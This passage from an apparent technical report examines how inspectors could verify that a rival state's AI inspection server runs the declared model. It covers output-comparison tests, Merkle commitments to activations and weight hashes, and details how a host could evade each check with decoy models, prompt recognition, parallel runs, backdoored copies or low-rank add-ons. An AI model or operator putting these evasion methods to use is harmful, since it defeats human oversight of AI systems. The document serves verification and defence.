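The checks so far all depend on something that State B provides, such as a deposited copy of the weights, a final layer, or numbers from the inspection server. If State B also sells the declared model to the public, State A's inspectors can open ordinary customer accounts that State B cannot link to them, send the same prompts to the public service and the inspection server, and compare the answers. If the inspection server runs last year's model as a decoy, the two sets of answers should differ.

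A model rarely gives the same long answer twice, so a difference between two answers proves little. The inspectors have to test whether the answers from the inspection server and from separate access come from the same probability distribution. Researchers built such tests for commercial customers, who can usually compare a suspect provider with a source they trust. State A has only two channels, both run by State B. State A's advantage is that State B does not know that inspectors are using one of them.

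### Counting matches between answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a test that needs only text from both sides. Let $k(y, y')$ be the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. With $P$ for the public service and $Q$ for the inspection server, the test estimates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\;y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')].$$

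The first two terms measure how similar each server's answers are to one another, and the last measures how similar the two servers' answers are to each other. If both servers run the same model, the terms cancel.

Suppose a prompt has one-token answers. The public service answers A, A, A, B and the inspection server answers A, B, B, B. Within each set, three of the six pairs match, or 0.5. Across the sets, 6 of the 16 pairs match, or 0.375. The estimated distance between the two sets is $0.5 + 0.5 - 2 \times 0.375 = 0.25$. To see whether 0.25 is large, the inspector shuffles the eight answers into two new groups of four and recomputes the distance. Of the 70 possible splits, 34 give 0.25 or more, so these answers are no evidence of a difference. If the same proportions held for 40 answers from each server, fewer than 1 in 50,000 splits would give a distance as large as the one between the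 original sets.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage, and an average of ten 50-token answers per prompt. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected compressed copies, and copies that add a statistical watermark to their text, in a median of 77.4% of trials. It did poorly when the only difference was between 32-bit and 16-bit weights, which matters little to State A. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but closely related models were harder to tell apart, and it distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B only 75% of the time.

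One of their experiments is relevant to the altered copy. They trained Llama 3 8B a little further on 1,000 examples, either Wikipedia text or computer code, and then tested it on Wikipedia passages. After one pass through the examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were code. Narrow training can therefore show up on unrelated prompts, which is encouraging for State A, although nobody in that experiment was trying to hide the training.

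### Ranking one answer against a hundred

Repeating a prompt ten times looks odd to a host that watches its traffic. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sends each prompt once. The tester needs a reference copy of the model, which answers the same prompt 100 times and scores every answer. Each token in an answer has a rank in the copy's list of likely next tokens, and the answer's score is the average logarithm of those ranks.

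If the suspect's answer scores $s$ and the copy's answers score $s_1, \dots, s_{100}$, the suspect's position among them is

$$r = \frac{1}{100}\Big(\#\{j : s_j < s\} + U\cdot\#\{j : s_j = s\}\Big),$$

where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. When the suspect runs the same model, $r$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Over 100 prompts, about ten positions should lie above 0.9. If 30 do, the suspect is choosing unlikely tokens too often.

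Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers that came from the substitute from none to all, and averaged the detection rates. The average was 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit copies of three models, but only 0.05 to 0.13 for 8-bit copies, close to the 5% false-alarm rate. Gao and colleagues' test did about as badly on the 8-bit copies. It did better in their own paper, but with 250 answers instead of 100 and a higher temperature. Hidden instructions were much easier to detect, and the rank test averaged at least 0.86 when the host secretly added text telling the model to ignore its safety rules.

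### One-word answers and random strings

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ. In *One Token Is Enough*, Qwen3-Max chose 42 all 30 times when asked for a random number between 1 and 100. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. The full test uses ten such requests in four languages and compares the distributions of answers by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The divergence was typically 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.46 between answers from different models.

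Across 165 models, at the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the test rejected 7.3% of honest servers and accepted 7.3% of impostors. With about 240 one-token queries, the error rate was 9.5%. Further queries helped little because they cannot separate models that respond in nearly the same way, so State A could not reduce the error much by repeating the test.

The method suits State A in that it needs only a trusted service for comparison, and the public service could be used for this. But it excluded models that always reason privately before they answer, including OpenAI's o-series. If the declared model is one of these, the published error rates do not apply.

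Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, also ask for random numbers and strings, but look for a server that uses the substitute only some of the time. They train a classifier on answers from the declared model and from likely substitutes, and then count "tells", answers that the declared model would rarely give. If the host sends a share $\epsilon$ of queries to the substitute, and a share $q$ of the substitute's answers are tells, the chance of seeing at least one tell in $m$ queries is

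$$1 - (1 - \epsilon q)^m.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $q = 0.5$, 60 queries give a 95% chance of seeing at least one tell. This test works when the declared model almost never produces a tell by accident. Otherwise the tester has to detect a small shift in the average, and halving the substitute's share quadruples the number of queries needed instead of doubling it.

For typical pairs of commercial models, about 64 queries distinguished honest service from 5% substitution, and 8 were enough at 40%. A stricter version with a fixed alarm limit detected 30% substitution 85% of the time with 80 queries, and raised false alarms 1.7% of the time. That figure excludes 54 of the 272 pairs, mainly closely related models, whose answers were too similar to tell apart.

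### Scoring the public service's text on the deposited copy

The remaining test measures how surprising each answer is to a reference copy. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, score an answer by

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}},$$

where $s_t$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy gives token $t$, $H_t$ is the value that $s_t$ should have on average, and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance. An honest answer scores around 0. In the three-token example from the output-layer check, with true probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, a 200-token answer from a model that swapped the probabilities of A and B would score about 3.4. The tester collects a batch of answers, counts those above 3, and flags the server if there are too many.

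State A's inspectors cannot run the test alone because it needs the weights. In a joint facility, though, it could expose a false deposit, which recomputation cannot do if State B runs the deposited model on the inspection server. The inspectors could collect a few hundred answers from the public service, and the facility could score them on the deposited copy. If the copy assigned low probability to those answers too often, State B would have deposited a different model from the one it sells. The inspectors would probably lose the accounts they had used, because State B could identify them by finding the same answers in its logs.

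The test in *API-TAIL* did well on most substitutes but poorly on the declared model's previous release, which had the same size. Mei and colleagues tried six substitutes for two open models, with short and long answers. When a tenth of 200 answers came from the substitute, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It caught the previous release 33%, 42%, 69% and 0% of the time in four settings. In the 0% setting, the rate rose to only 7% when a quarter of 400 answers came from the substitute. This is a problem for State A because the previous release is the most obvious decoy.

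The tests did not include a server that uses the substitute for every answer, as a false deposit would imply. The method first fits a single temperature to the whole batch, so if another model wrote the entire batch, the fitted temperature could shift to suit that model's answers and hide part of the difference.

| Test | What the tester needs | Answers from the suspect server | Stronger results | Weaker results |
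|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting matches | Answers from a trusted server | 250 | Every swap between unrelated models | 75–76% of swaps between some close Llama relatives |
| Ranking one answer | Reference copy, 100 answers per prompt | 100 | Hidden instructions, averaging 0.86 or more | 4-bit copies 0.39–0.64; 8-bit copies 0.05–0.13 |
| One-word answers | Answers from a trusted server | About 240 | 9.5% error rate over 165 models | Hidden-reasoning models excluded |
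| Random strings | Answers from a trusted server and from likely substitutes | 80 | 85% detection of 30% substitution | 54 of 272 pairs too similar |
| Surprise on a reference copy | Reference copy | 200 | At least 69% detection of 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings | 0–69% for the previous release |

### Honest reasons to differ

A public service may answer differently from the inspection server even when both run the declared model. It may have its own system prompt, temperature and filters, and it may run compressed weights or divide its traffic among data centres with different software. State B could cite any of these differences to explain a mismatch.

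When Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models in 2024, they flagged a service only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of the weights. They flagged 11. Other tests are too strict for comparing providers. Zhang and colleagues' method distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same open model, probably because of compression and differences in software. In *One Token Is Enough*, 10 of 34 such pairs differed more than some pairs of different models did.

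Mei and colleagues went furthest in allowing for honest differences. They fitted a temperature, which removes most of the effect of that setting, and then ran the reference copy in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, including a default system prompt, several number formats, and penalties that discourage repetition. The alarm threshold had to accept honest batches from every configuration. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. Without the penalty configurations, it rose to 27% on the model developer's own service.

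This tolerance badly weakens other tests. When Mei and colleagues gave the match-counting and rank tests a threshold that accepted all of these configurations, neither detected any of the 10% substitutions. Some honest services still fail the new test. It flagged a provider that openly added its own system prompt in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% with long ones.

State A can rule out some innocent explanations for a mismatch by asking State B to run the inspection server with the public service's system prompt, temperature and number format, and to declare any remaining differences before the comparison. It can also compare samples taken from the public service through separate accounts on different days, to see how much the service normally varies. If these samples differ from each other as much as they differ from the inspection server's outputs, the mismatch is not evidence of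 tampering.

Filters are harder to deal with. *One Token Is Enough* leaves refusals out of its comparison, so that a change in filters doesn't look like a change of model. That makes sense for questions about random colours. But the public service may refuse most questions about breaking into a power company's network, while the inspectors will have asked State B to switch off the filters on their server. This makes the two channels hardest to compare on the subject State A cares about most. The inspectors can fall back on related tasks that the filters allow, such as finding bugs in ordinary code. Last year's model would probably do worse on those too, but a copy trained only to forget how to write attacks might not.

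### When the host recognises the test

On the inspection server, State B can answer questions about Wikipedia and random numbers with the declared model and use the decoy only for hacking tasks. A comparison built from everyday prompts would then show perfect agreement. The partial substitution experiments don't cover this case, because the substitute in them answered a random share of the queries.

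In experiments on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, *Trust from afar* (2026) found that the choice of prompts matters more than the way the host has changed the model. A server that switched models to get past challenges made of repeated tokens failed on the first mixed challenge. A copy with a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, passed every ordinary kind of prompt but failed a single query aimed at the trigger. State B's altered copy is similar, and State A already knows that the trigger is a request for attack code. So the comparison has to include the hacking tasks, despite the filters.

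State A has to keep State B from recognising its public accounts. Eighty requests for a random string from one new account would stand out, so the inspectors would have to spread them over many accounts and mix them with ordinary questions. Zhu and colleagues drew their prompts from real conversations to avoid this problem, but they did not test a host that knows the method and reroutes the prompts most likely to expose it. The prompts in *One Token Is Enough* can be reworded endlessly, though nobody has yet checked that rewording leaves the distributions unchanged. Once State B recognises an account, it can answer that account with the decoy too, and the outputs will match those from the inspection server. A host can also tune a substitute to resemble its target closely enough to pass a particular check, as Zhang and colleagues note.

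Sending identical prompts to both channels also lets State B link the two sets of queries, because it can search the logs of both. If the inspectors use the inspection server first, State B can watch for the same prompts on the public service. If they use the public service first, the inspection server can look up each new prompt in the public logs and run the declared model whenever it finds a match.

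The inspectors can avoid this by using different prompts from one large collection. For example, they could divide 400 hacking tasks at random, send 200 to each channel and compare success rates. If the public service solved 60% and the inspection server 40%, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times if both were equally skilled. This method needs more prompts than sending both channels the same ones, because some of the difference between the two sets of answers comes from the tasks. It would also miss a small loss of skill, since detecting a gap of 5 percentage points would take several thousand tasks.

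State B can still identify accounts by their payments, network addresses or the subject of their questions. A state can also demand more information about its residents' accounts than a company can. *Trust from afar* concludes that no statistical test can rule out a switch of models during an audit, and proposes adding a cryptographic proof that ties each answer to a fixed model.

### What agreement proves

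Agreement between the two channels shows that they behave alike on the prompts the inspectors tried. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three resellers of commercial models and found, for instance, that one reseller's GPT-5 differed from the official service on maths and science questions. It warns that passing the test would not have certified that a reseller's service was faithful. Still, agreement gives State A evidence that State B uses the declared model for its customers as well as for its inspectors, which no check on the inspection server alone can provide.

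Matching text does not show that the activations are authentic, because State B can edit them or take them from a parallel run and still pass every test in the table.

Inspectors can partly check the activations by fitting the output matrix as in the output-layer check, but with hidden states from the inspection server and log-probabilities for the same prompts from the public service. State B could not match the log-probabilities to a false state unless it recognised the inspectors' accounts. Each prompt gives only one reliable pair, the state at the prompt's last token and the probabilities of the answer's first token, because the two answers may diverge after that. The fit would therefore take thousands of short queries. Both channels would also need the same system prompt.

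Edits to layer 40 and a fixed recoding of the final state would still pass this comparison, as they pass the output-layer check. The comparison might expose a parallel run that took its activations from an unrelated harmless model, because that model's final states would predict the public log-probabilities poorly. Activations from a slightly altered copy would produce much smaller errors, which numerical noise might hide.

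Log-probabilities can also show whether a service runs a descendant of a known model. Kim and Lee, in *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, tested 182 variants from six model families and needed only one log-probability per token. Their method separated descendants from other models in the same family with scores from 0.85 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. It could not tell which descendant was running, and it failed when the host used a system prompt designed to defeat it. An altered copy of the declared model is a descendant, so State A would still not know whether it was querying the copy or the original. Kim and Lee recommend using such evidence to decide what to investigate, not as proof.

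These comparisons work only if State B sells access to the declared model. Inspectors have no separate access to a model that is unreleased or that State B keeps for its own hackers. If the public service runs an older or weaker version, its outputs would differ from the inspection server's even if the host were honest, so inspectors would have nothing valid to compare the server with.

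## Fixing the activations before the inspector asks

An unreleased model has no public service to compare against, so State A's inspectors have only what the inspection server sends them. They can still require State B to commit to its activations before it learns what they will check. Otherwise, State B could prepare correct activations for that check and falsify the rest.

If the inspectors read a thousand answers and then ask for the layer-40 activations of one, State B could have written all thousand with a decoy model. When the request arrives, it runs the declared model once over that answer and sends the activations, which will match any recomputation.

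Commercial auditors face the same problem. *CertClaim* (2026) checks which model a coding service runs. It sends some short test requests without the tools that a coding program normally provides, so a provider could recognise them and answer them with the advertised model. In a simulation of this attack, two altered models escaped detection only if the provider recognised most of the test requests. The provider might also recognise whole audit sessions, and the paper's remedy is to draw the audit tasks from the same software projects as other customers' requests. State A's inspectors can't hide this way on the inspection channel, but they can make State B fix all its activations before they choose which ones to examine.

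State B could fix its activations by sending them all immediately, but one exchange produces over a gigabyte across all layers, and State B will not want to reveal that much. It can instead send a 32-byte commitment, which also fixes them.

### Commitments and Merkle trees

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into a short value, 32 bytes in this case. Changing a single bit of the data gives an unrelated value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same value. If State B publishes the hash of a file today and hands over the file next month, State A can hash the file to confirm that it has not changed. The published hash, called a commitment, hides the file from anyone who cannot guess its contents. Short or predictable data needs random filler added before hashing, because otherwise anyone could hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches a committed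 verdict.

A Merkle tree lets State B prove any one activation without revealing the others. With a single hash of all the activations, it would have to reveal every one. For an eight-token answer, State B hashes each token's activation, then joins the eight hashes in pairs and hashes each pair to get four. It repeats this to get two hashes, then one. State B publishes only this last hash, the root.

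To open position 3, State B sends that activation and three hashes: one for position 4, one for positions 1 and 2 together, and one for positions 5 to 8 together. State A hashes the activation, joins its hash with the one for position 4, hashes the pair, and continues upward until it reaches a root. If that root matches the published one, State B had already fixed the activation when it published. Each doubling of the record adds one hash to the proof. Opening one position out of 1,024 takes 10 hashes, or 320 bytes, and opening one out of ten million takes 24.

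An inspection would use the tree as follows.

1. The inspectors send a prompt. State B's server writes an answer and stores the activations for every token at the agreed layers.
2. State B builds a tree over all these positions and publishes the root with the answer.
3. The inspectors pick positions at random.
4. State B sends the activations at those positions, with the hashes needed to rebuild the root.
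5. The inspectors rebuild the root, then compare the activations with reference values, for instance from a joint facility that reruns the model.

State B could refuse to reveal the activations at an awkward position. Cankaya's draft design for checking an agreement between rival states, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, treats data that is missing or does not match its hash as an outright failure. Under that rule, State B could not withhold activations after seeing the questions without failing the check.

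### How many positions to open

Suppose a fraction $f$ of the committed activations is false. A random position is genuine with probability $1-f$, and $n$ random positions are all genuine with probability $(1-f)^n$. The chance of opening at least one false activation is therefore

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

With $f = 1\%$ and $n = 300$, the chance of opening at least one false activation is $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$. That chance is about the same for a record of ten million positions as for one of a hundred thousand. At 16 kilobytes each, 300 openings total about 5 megabytes per layer. For smaller $f$, the inspectors need about $3/f$ openings to keep the chance at 95%. If only 0.1% of activations are false, 300 openings give a 26% chance, and the inspectors need about 3,000 to reach 95%.

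State B's earlier edit removed the component along $v$ from every activation, so $f$ is 100% and one opening is enough if the comparison can detect the edit. State B would be harder to catch if it falsified only the answers that matter. If it falsifies 20 hacking tasks out of 10,000 queries, $f$ is 0.2%, and 300 random openings miss all of them more than half the time. The inspectors should open at least one position in every answer, which is certain to hit any answer that is false throughout. This takes 10,000 openings, or 160 megabytes. They should also open more positions in the hacking tasks than elsewhere.

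The formula assumes that the inspectors recognise every false activation they open. If the comparison detects only one in five false activations, as it might for a slightly altered copy, the effective $f$ falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of detection with 300 openings falls from 95% to 45%. The same formula applies to false alarms. If an honest activation fails the comparison 1% of the time and failures are independent, 300 openings will produce at least one failure in 95% of inspections of an honest server. The inspectors therefore need a very low false-alarm rate per position, or they need to average over many positions.

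State B must not be able to predict which positions the inspectors will open before it publishes the root. If a fixed rule derived the positions from the root, State B could compute them privately, change some filler in the tree, and try again until the positions missed every false entry. With 1% of entries false and 300 openings, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, so State B would need about 20 attempts. The inspectors can prevent this by choosing the positions with their own random number and revealing it only after State B has published the root. If State B worries that they will pick positions to learn its secrets, both sides can commit to random numbers in advance and combine them.

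### Liu's library of reference features

The inspectors also need something to compare the opened activations with. Liu's April 2026 study uses a library of reference values so that the verifier does not have to rerun the model. The method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. Many of these features are interpretable, so one might be active on people's names and another on arithmetic.

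For each token, the host keeps the 32 strongest features at one agreed layer and their values. Each entry in the tree also contains the position, the model's name, a one-time number, and hashes of the prompt and the answer, so the host cannot reuse an old tree for a new question. The report takes 224 bytes per request. Producing it added 18.5% to the running time when the server handled one request at a time and 2.1% when it handled 32 together.

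The library covers 96 prompts and eight kinds of task, including arithmetic, factual recall and grammar. For each prompt, Liu ran the genuine model with different number formats and attention code, and recorded the average value $\mu_j$ and the spread $\sigma_j$ of each of the 32 strongest features. If an opened entry has the values $f_j$, its score is

$$z = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{j}\frac{|f_j-\mu_j|}{\sigma_j},$$

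averaged over the prompts in use. A feature missing from the entry counts as zero. Honest runs typically scored a little under 1. The threshold was the highest score in any honest run, which was 1.51 for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.09 for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. (The numbers in the names give the billions of weights.)

The check rejected all 17 attackers. In the simplest attacks, the host ran another model and used a fixed formula to convert its activations into the declared model's format. In the harder ones, Liu also trained the substitute to imitate the declared model's activations.

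| Declared model | Substitute | Score, as a multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | four other models, converted | 35 to 54 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-0.6B, trained to imitate | 2.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | its chat version, trained to imitate | 97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B, converted | 260 |
| Gemma-2-9B | chat version of Gemma-2-2B, trained to imitate | 40 |

The smallest margin, 2.8, came from training the substitute for 24 minutes on one rented chip, which cost about 32 cents and lowered its score from 57 to 4.2. More effort of the same kind didn't help. A larger add-on network trained for twice as many steps scored 6.4, and an attacker who could train directly against the scoring rule got no lower than 5.0. Full retraining, which a state could afford, has not been tested.

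The evidence on false alarms is also thin. Liu first set the Qwen threshold at 1.13, using 64 honest runs. Of the next 48 honest runs, 24 scored above it, mainly because they used different random seeds. The final threshold of 1.51 is the highest score among all 112 runs, and no fresh runs have tested it. The statistical upper limit on the false-alarm rate, 2.6% per opening, assumes that future runs will resemble these.

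Liu also calculates how well a forger could do without running the declared model. The best possible choice of 32 feature values, scored against all 96 prompts, still scores 44, or 29 times the threshold. But that minimum applies to any 32 values, including an honest host's, and honest runs scored no more than 1.51, so the honest scores must come from comparing each activation with the reference for its own prompt. A forger who recognised the prompt could then copy its published values and score close to zero. To prevent this, the verifier would have to keep the reference library secret, which Liu lists as future work.

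State B's altered copy is probably harder to detect than any of these substitutes. The closest case in the study replaced the base version of Gemma-2-2B with the chat version. Though not trained to imitate the original, the chat version scored 2.3 times the threshold on an older form of the score, which Liu describes as the closest call for that model. Chat training changes how a model behaves on nearly every subject, whereas a copy trained only to forget how to write attack code might match the original on grammar and arithmetic. None of the eight kinds of task in the library concerns hacking. The study also stops at models with 9 billion weights, partly because nobody had released sparse autoencoders for models of 70 billion or more.

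### The comparison with SVIP

Liu tested 11 of the attackers against both this check and a version of SVIP, the test that only the declared model's hidden states should pass. The commitment check rejected all 11, and the SVIP-style check accepted all 11.

In the SVIP version, the verifier asks for proof after receiving the answer, so the attackers answered with a substitute model and ran the genuine model to respond to the check. In the commitment test, they instead committed to the substitute's activations. An attacker who ran the genuine model on every answer before committing would have passed both tests.

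The comparison therefore shows how much more the commitment makes an attacker compute. If a verifier checks one answer in a hundred, an attacker facing SVIP has to run the declared model on only that one, whereas an attacker facing commitments has to run it on all hundred, since any of them might be opened. A customer could get much the same effect from SVIP by demanding the proof with every answer, although SVIP covers only the prompt.

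### VeriLLM

*VeriLLM* uses the same order of events but checks activations by recomputing them, across a network of computers run by strangers. One computer generates the answer, or several do so in sequence, each handling a block of layers. They sign a Merkle root for each token's hidden state. Other computers with the same weights then rerun the finished text in one pass and publish roots for their own results. Once all the roots are public, the system draws random positions that the computers could not predict, using a method anyone can check afterwards. All the computers reveal their values at those positions, which must match their roots and agree with each other within a tolerance, so a checker that skipped the work would have no valid values to reveal.

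In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the system detected over 99.9% of runs with 8-bit weights, and a separate analysis of its thresholds found a false-alarm rate of 1.9%. Without the Merkle commitments, 17.2% of attempts to tamper with the hidden states went undetected. Opening a 0.2% sample of entries instead of a 1% sample raised the miss rate from under 0.01% to 1.6%.

*VeriLLM* goes further than Liu's check by also comparing the activations with the text. The last checker computes the most likely token from the final hidden state and compares it with the token in the answer, which can expose a parallel run. The on-chain version of the rule, which the network enforces automatically, tests only the last token. A decoy would often get a single token right, so an inspector should test all of them. The comparison also assumes temperature zero. At other settings, the inspector needs to set the seed.

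Each entry in the tree is a single 32-bit number, which keeps openings small but lets them leak neighbouring entries. An opening includes the hash of the neighbouring number, and a computer can recover that number by trying all of its roughly four billion possible values. State B would want random filler in every entry to prevent this.

The system also depends on conditions that two rival states lack. It assumes that most of the computers in the network are honest, it takes away the deposits of those that cheat, and it makes checks look exactly like ordinary requests. An inspection has only two parties, with opposed interests, but the rule that everyone commits before anyone learns the positions would still work.

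### When the host can afford both models

A commitment shows when State B fixed its activations, not that they produced the text the inspectors received. State B can run the declared model in parallel with a decoy, building the tree from the declared model's genuine activations while the decoy generates the answers, and every opening will pass. Including a hash of the answer in each entry, as Liu does, doesn't help, because State B can put that hash next to any activations. Baser and colleagues, whose method also has the host commit to its activations, acknowledge that their commitment checks "do not establish provenance".

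Liu answers with the economic argument described earlier, that a parallel run saves a provider only 3%. That figure comes from one graphics card, with 200 prompts and 96-token answers, and Liu warns that it may not hold elsewhere. Other measurements suggest that a provider could save far more. In *VeriLLM*'s tests, checking took 33 milliseconds for a request that took 1,278 milliseconds to answer, a wider gap than the three- to fivefold difference in *DiFR*. If reading took a quarter of the compute that honest service takes, and the decoy a tenth, the provider would use about 35% as much compute as an honest one. The economic argument may therefore fail even against a company.

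A verifier could require a Merkle root of the activations for each token before the next one appears. The provider could then no longer wait for the finished text to compute the activations, and would have to run the declared model token by token alongside the decoy. This would cost more than honest service, so the provider would not save money by cheating.

*One Token Is Enough* sets aside the provider that reproduces the declared model's answers to every prompt, on the grounds that this amounts to running the declared model. That is enough for a commercial customer but not for inspectors, because State B may also have a model that it never declared. State B would still have a reason to reproduce the answers, because it gains a hidden model, not cheaper service. Even token by token, this takes little extra compute at the scale of an inspection.

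Fear of exposure could still deter State B. Cankaya describes a state that secretly breaks an agreement as a covert adversary, which is deterred when the chance of being caught, multiplied by the resulting harm to it, exceeds the expected gain. Such a state has to escape detection at every inspection, so if each has a 26% chance of finding a false entry, ten have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a parallel run that commits to the declared model's genuine activations leaves no false entries to find, so opening more positions would not help.

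The inspectors could instead check the text with a fixed seed, as described earlier. This would force State B to generate the answers with the declared model, at least on the inspection server.

To cover more than that server, Cankaya proposes that the inspecting state make the commitments itself. Its devices would sit on the network cables of the host's data centre, hash all the traffic, and send out only the hashes. The host would keep the data and produce any samples the inspectors later requested, and a sealed facility would rerun the computations behind them. State B could not leave its hackers' traffic out of this record, as it could with a log it kept itself. It would also have to worry about tests not yet invented, since the inspectors could recheck old records with better software. The design depends on guards and sensors to stop State B from running cables around the devices. The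 proposal is a working draft and leaves open how much of a data centre's ordinary traffic a rerun could account for.

### Reference values for a secret model

Both Liu's library and VeriLLM's recomputation use models with public weights, so anyone can produce the reference values. If the model is secret, it matters who produces them.

If State B prepares the library, it can take the values from a decoy, as it could when supplying the training data for SVIP. State A's inspectors could instead build the library from activations they received in earlier inspections. That would show whether the same model is still answering, which is useful if the earlier inspections took place before State B had anything to hide, but not if the decoy had been answering from the start.

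A joint facility with a copy of the declared weights could run the reference prompts itself. For Liu's method, it would also have to train a sparse autoencoder on the secret model, whereas Liu used ready-made ones. It would be simpler for the facility to rerun the model on whichever answers the inspectors choose. The library would be worth building if State B agreed to bring its weights into the facility only once, because the inspectors could then keep checking without them.

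Cankaya's version of such a facility is inside the host's data centre and is connected to the outside only by tightly controlled links. It contains at least three small computer clusters built from separate supply chains, one that the host trusts, one that the inspecting state trusts, and one that a third party trusts. All the clusters receive the same inputs, and no result leaves the building unless their outputs agree.

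Within each cluster, the machine that reruns the model receives the inputs but not the activations that the host reported. If it had the reported values, a hacked machine could return them without computing anything. A separate, much simpler device compares the rerun activations with the reported ones. The facility would still depend on State B to supply the right weights, and a hash of the weights, published in advance, can only partly ensure that it does.

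## What a hash of the weights proves

When State B declares the model, it can hash the weight file and hand over the 32-byte result. When it later brings weights to a joint facility, the facility hashes them and checks that the two values match. Tinfoil (2026) reports that its tool packaged and hashed a 554-gigabyte model in under 14 minutes. At that speed, a 5-terabyte model would take about two hours.

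The hash fixes which weights "the declared model" refers to, but it does not describe the model. Nobody can tell from the 32 bytes alone whether the model can break into a power company's network or only check spelling.

### One hash, a salted commitment or a tree

A plain hash lets anyone who has a file test whether it is the registered one. If State B's secret model were a copy of a public one, State A could find out by hashing public models until one matched. If thieves stole State B's weights, their buyers could use the registered hash to confirm that the weights were genuine. State B can prevent both by hashing the file together with a salt, the random filler described earlier, and giving the salt only to the facility. But one model registered twice with different salts then looks like two models to State A, so only the facility can tell whether a "new" model is new.

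A single hash also shows only whether the weights match exactly. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), who were trying to save storage on sites that host models, explain in *TensorDex* that hashing whole files cannot reveal what two files share if they differ by even one byte. *ZipLLM* (2025) instead hashes each tensor (a weight matrix or similar block of numbers) and so finds identical tensors in models from different publishers.

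State B could build a Merkle tree from such per-tensor hashes and register its root. If it then froze the final layer and retrained the rest, the signature checks could not detect the change, but the facility would see that the output matrix still matched and the earlier layers did not. If State B deposits only its final layer, the tree also lets it prove that this layer belongs to the registered model without revealing the others. Each tensor's hash needs its own salt, or State A could see which layers State B had retrained since the last version.

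A hash of the weights depends on both their values and how the file stores them. Saving the same weights in a different order changes the hash, so *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) makes the order part of its hash tree. The registered record should also cover the configuration file and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, since changing either can make the same weights behave differently.

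### From the end of training to the inspection

Mihai Maruseac, who leads the AI working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), says in the foundation's *Signing the Future* (2026) that the developer should hash the weights during training or immediately afterwards. He mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs by corrupting a saved copy of the model. A hash taken after such sabotage would match the corrupted weights. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), the training platform records and signs the hash, so the engineer who submitted the job cannot choose it. This separation gives a rival state little assurance, because State B owns the platform too.

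State B then lodges the value somewhere it cannot be altered later. State B could give it directly to State A, since a salted commitment reveals nothing about the weights, but a copy held by a third party would settle any dispute about what State B lodged and when. The date matters because State B should commit before it learns which tasks the inspectors will use.

At the inspection, the facility has to read the weights itself, because State B could copy a reported hash from the register. The facility could instead have the inspection server hash its weights together with a fresh random number, and compare the result with the hash of its own copy and the same number. A match would show that State B still has the file, but State B could keep the file on a disk while the server runs a decoy.

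### Five hard cases

| What State B does | Does the registered hash still match? | Should the inspector care? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes one bit | No | Enough to ask why |
| Compresses the weights | No | Yes, until the facility has repeated the compression |
| Loads a small add-on beside the original weights | Yes | Yes, more than in any other case |
| Splits the weights across many machines | Yes for the file, but no machine holds the file | Only if the pieces don't add up to the registered model |
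| Updates the model every week | No | Yes, because earlier results may no longer apply |

Flipping a single bit in the weights changes their hash completely, whether or not the flip matters to the model. If a weight of 0.5 is stored in BF16, flipping its lowest bit gives about 0.504, which nobody would notice. Flipping the top bit of its exponent gives about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$, which would probably wreck the model. With a hash tree, the facility can find the affected tensor, and if it still has the registered copy, it can see exactly what changed.

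A 4-bit copy may answer almost exactly as the original does, but its hash is different. The facility can check that the copy came from the registered weights by compressing those weights itself and comparing hashes. The hashes should match if the compression method is repeatable and State B has recorded the method and all its settings. The facility should not skip this step on the assumption that compression is harmless. A draft proposal by Sharif to the body that sets internet standards cites research in which attackers planted malicious weights in compressed models, and 88.7% of the attempts succeeded while passing standard security checks.

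A hash that changes little when the model changes little would let State B's altered copy pass inspection. *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping* (2025) describes such a hash for small image-recognition networks. Its value stays close to the original after further training or after someone deletes part of the network, which suits an owner looking for pirated copies.

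**A small add-on.** Instead of changing a weight matrix $W$, State B can train two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ and have the server use

$$W' = W + AB.$$

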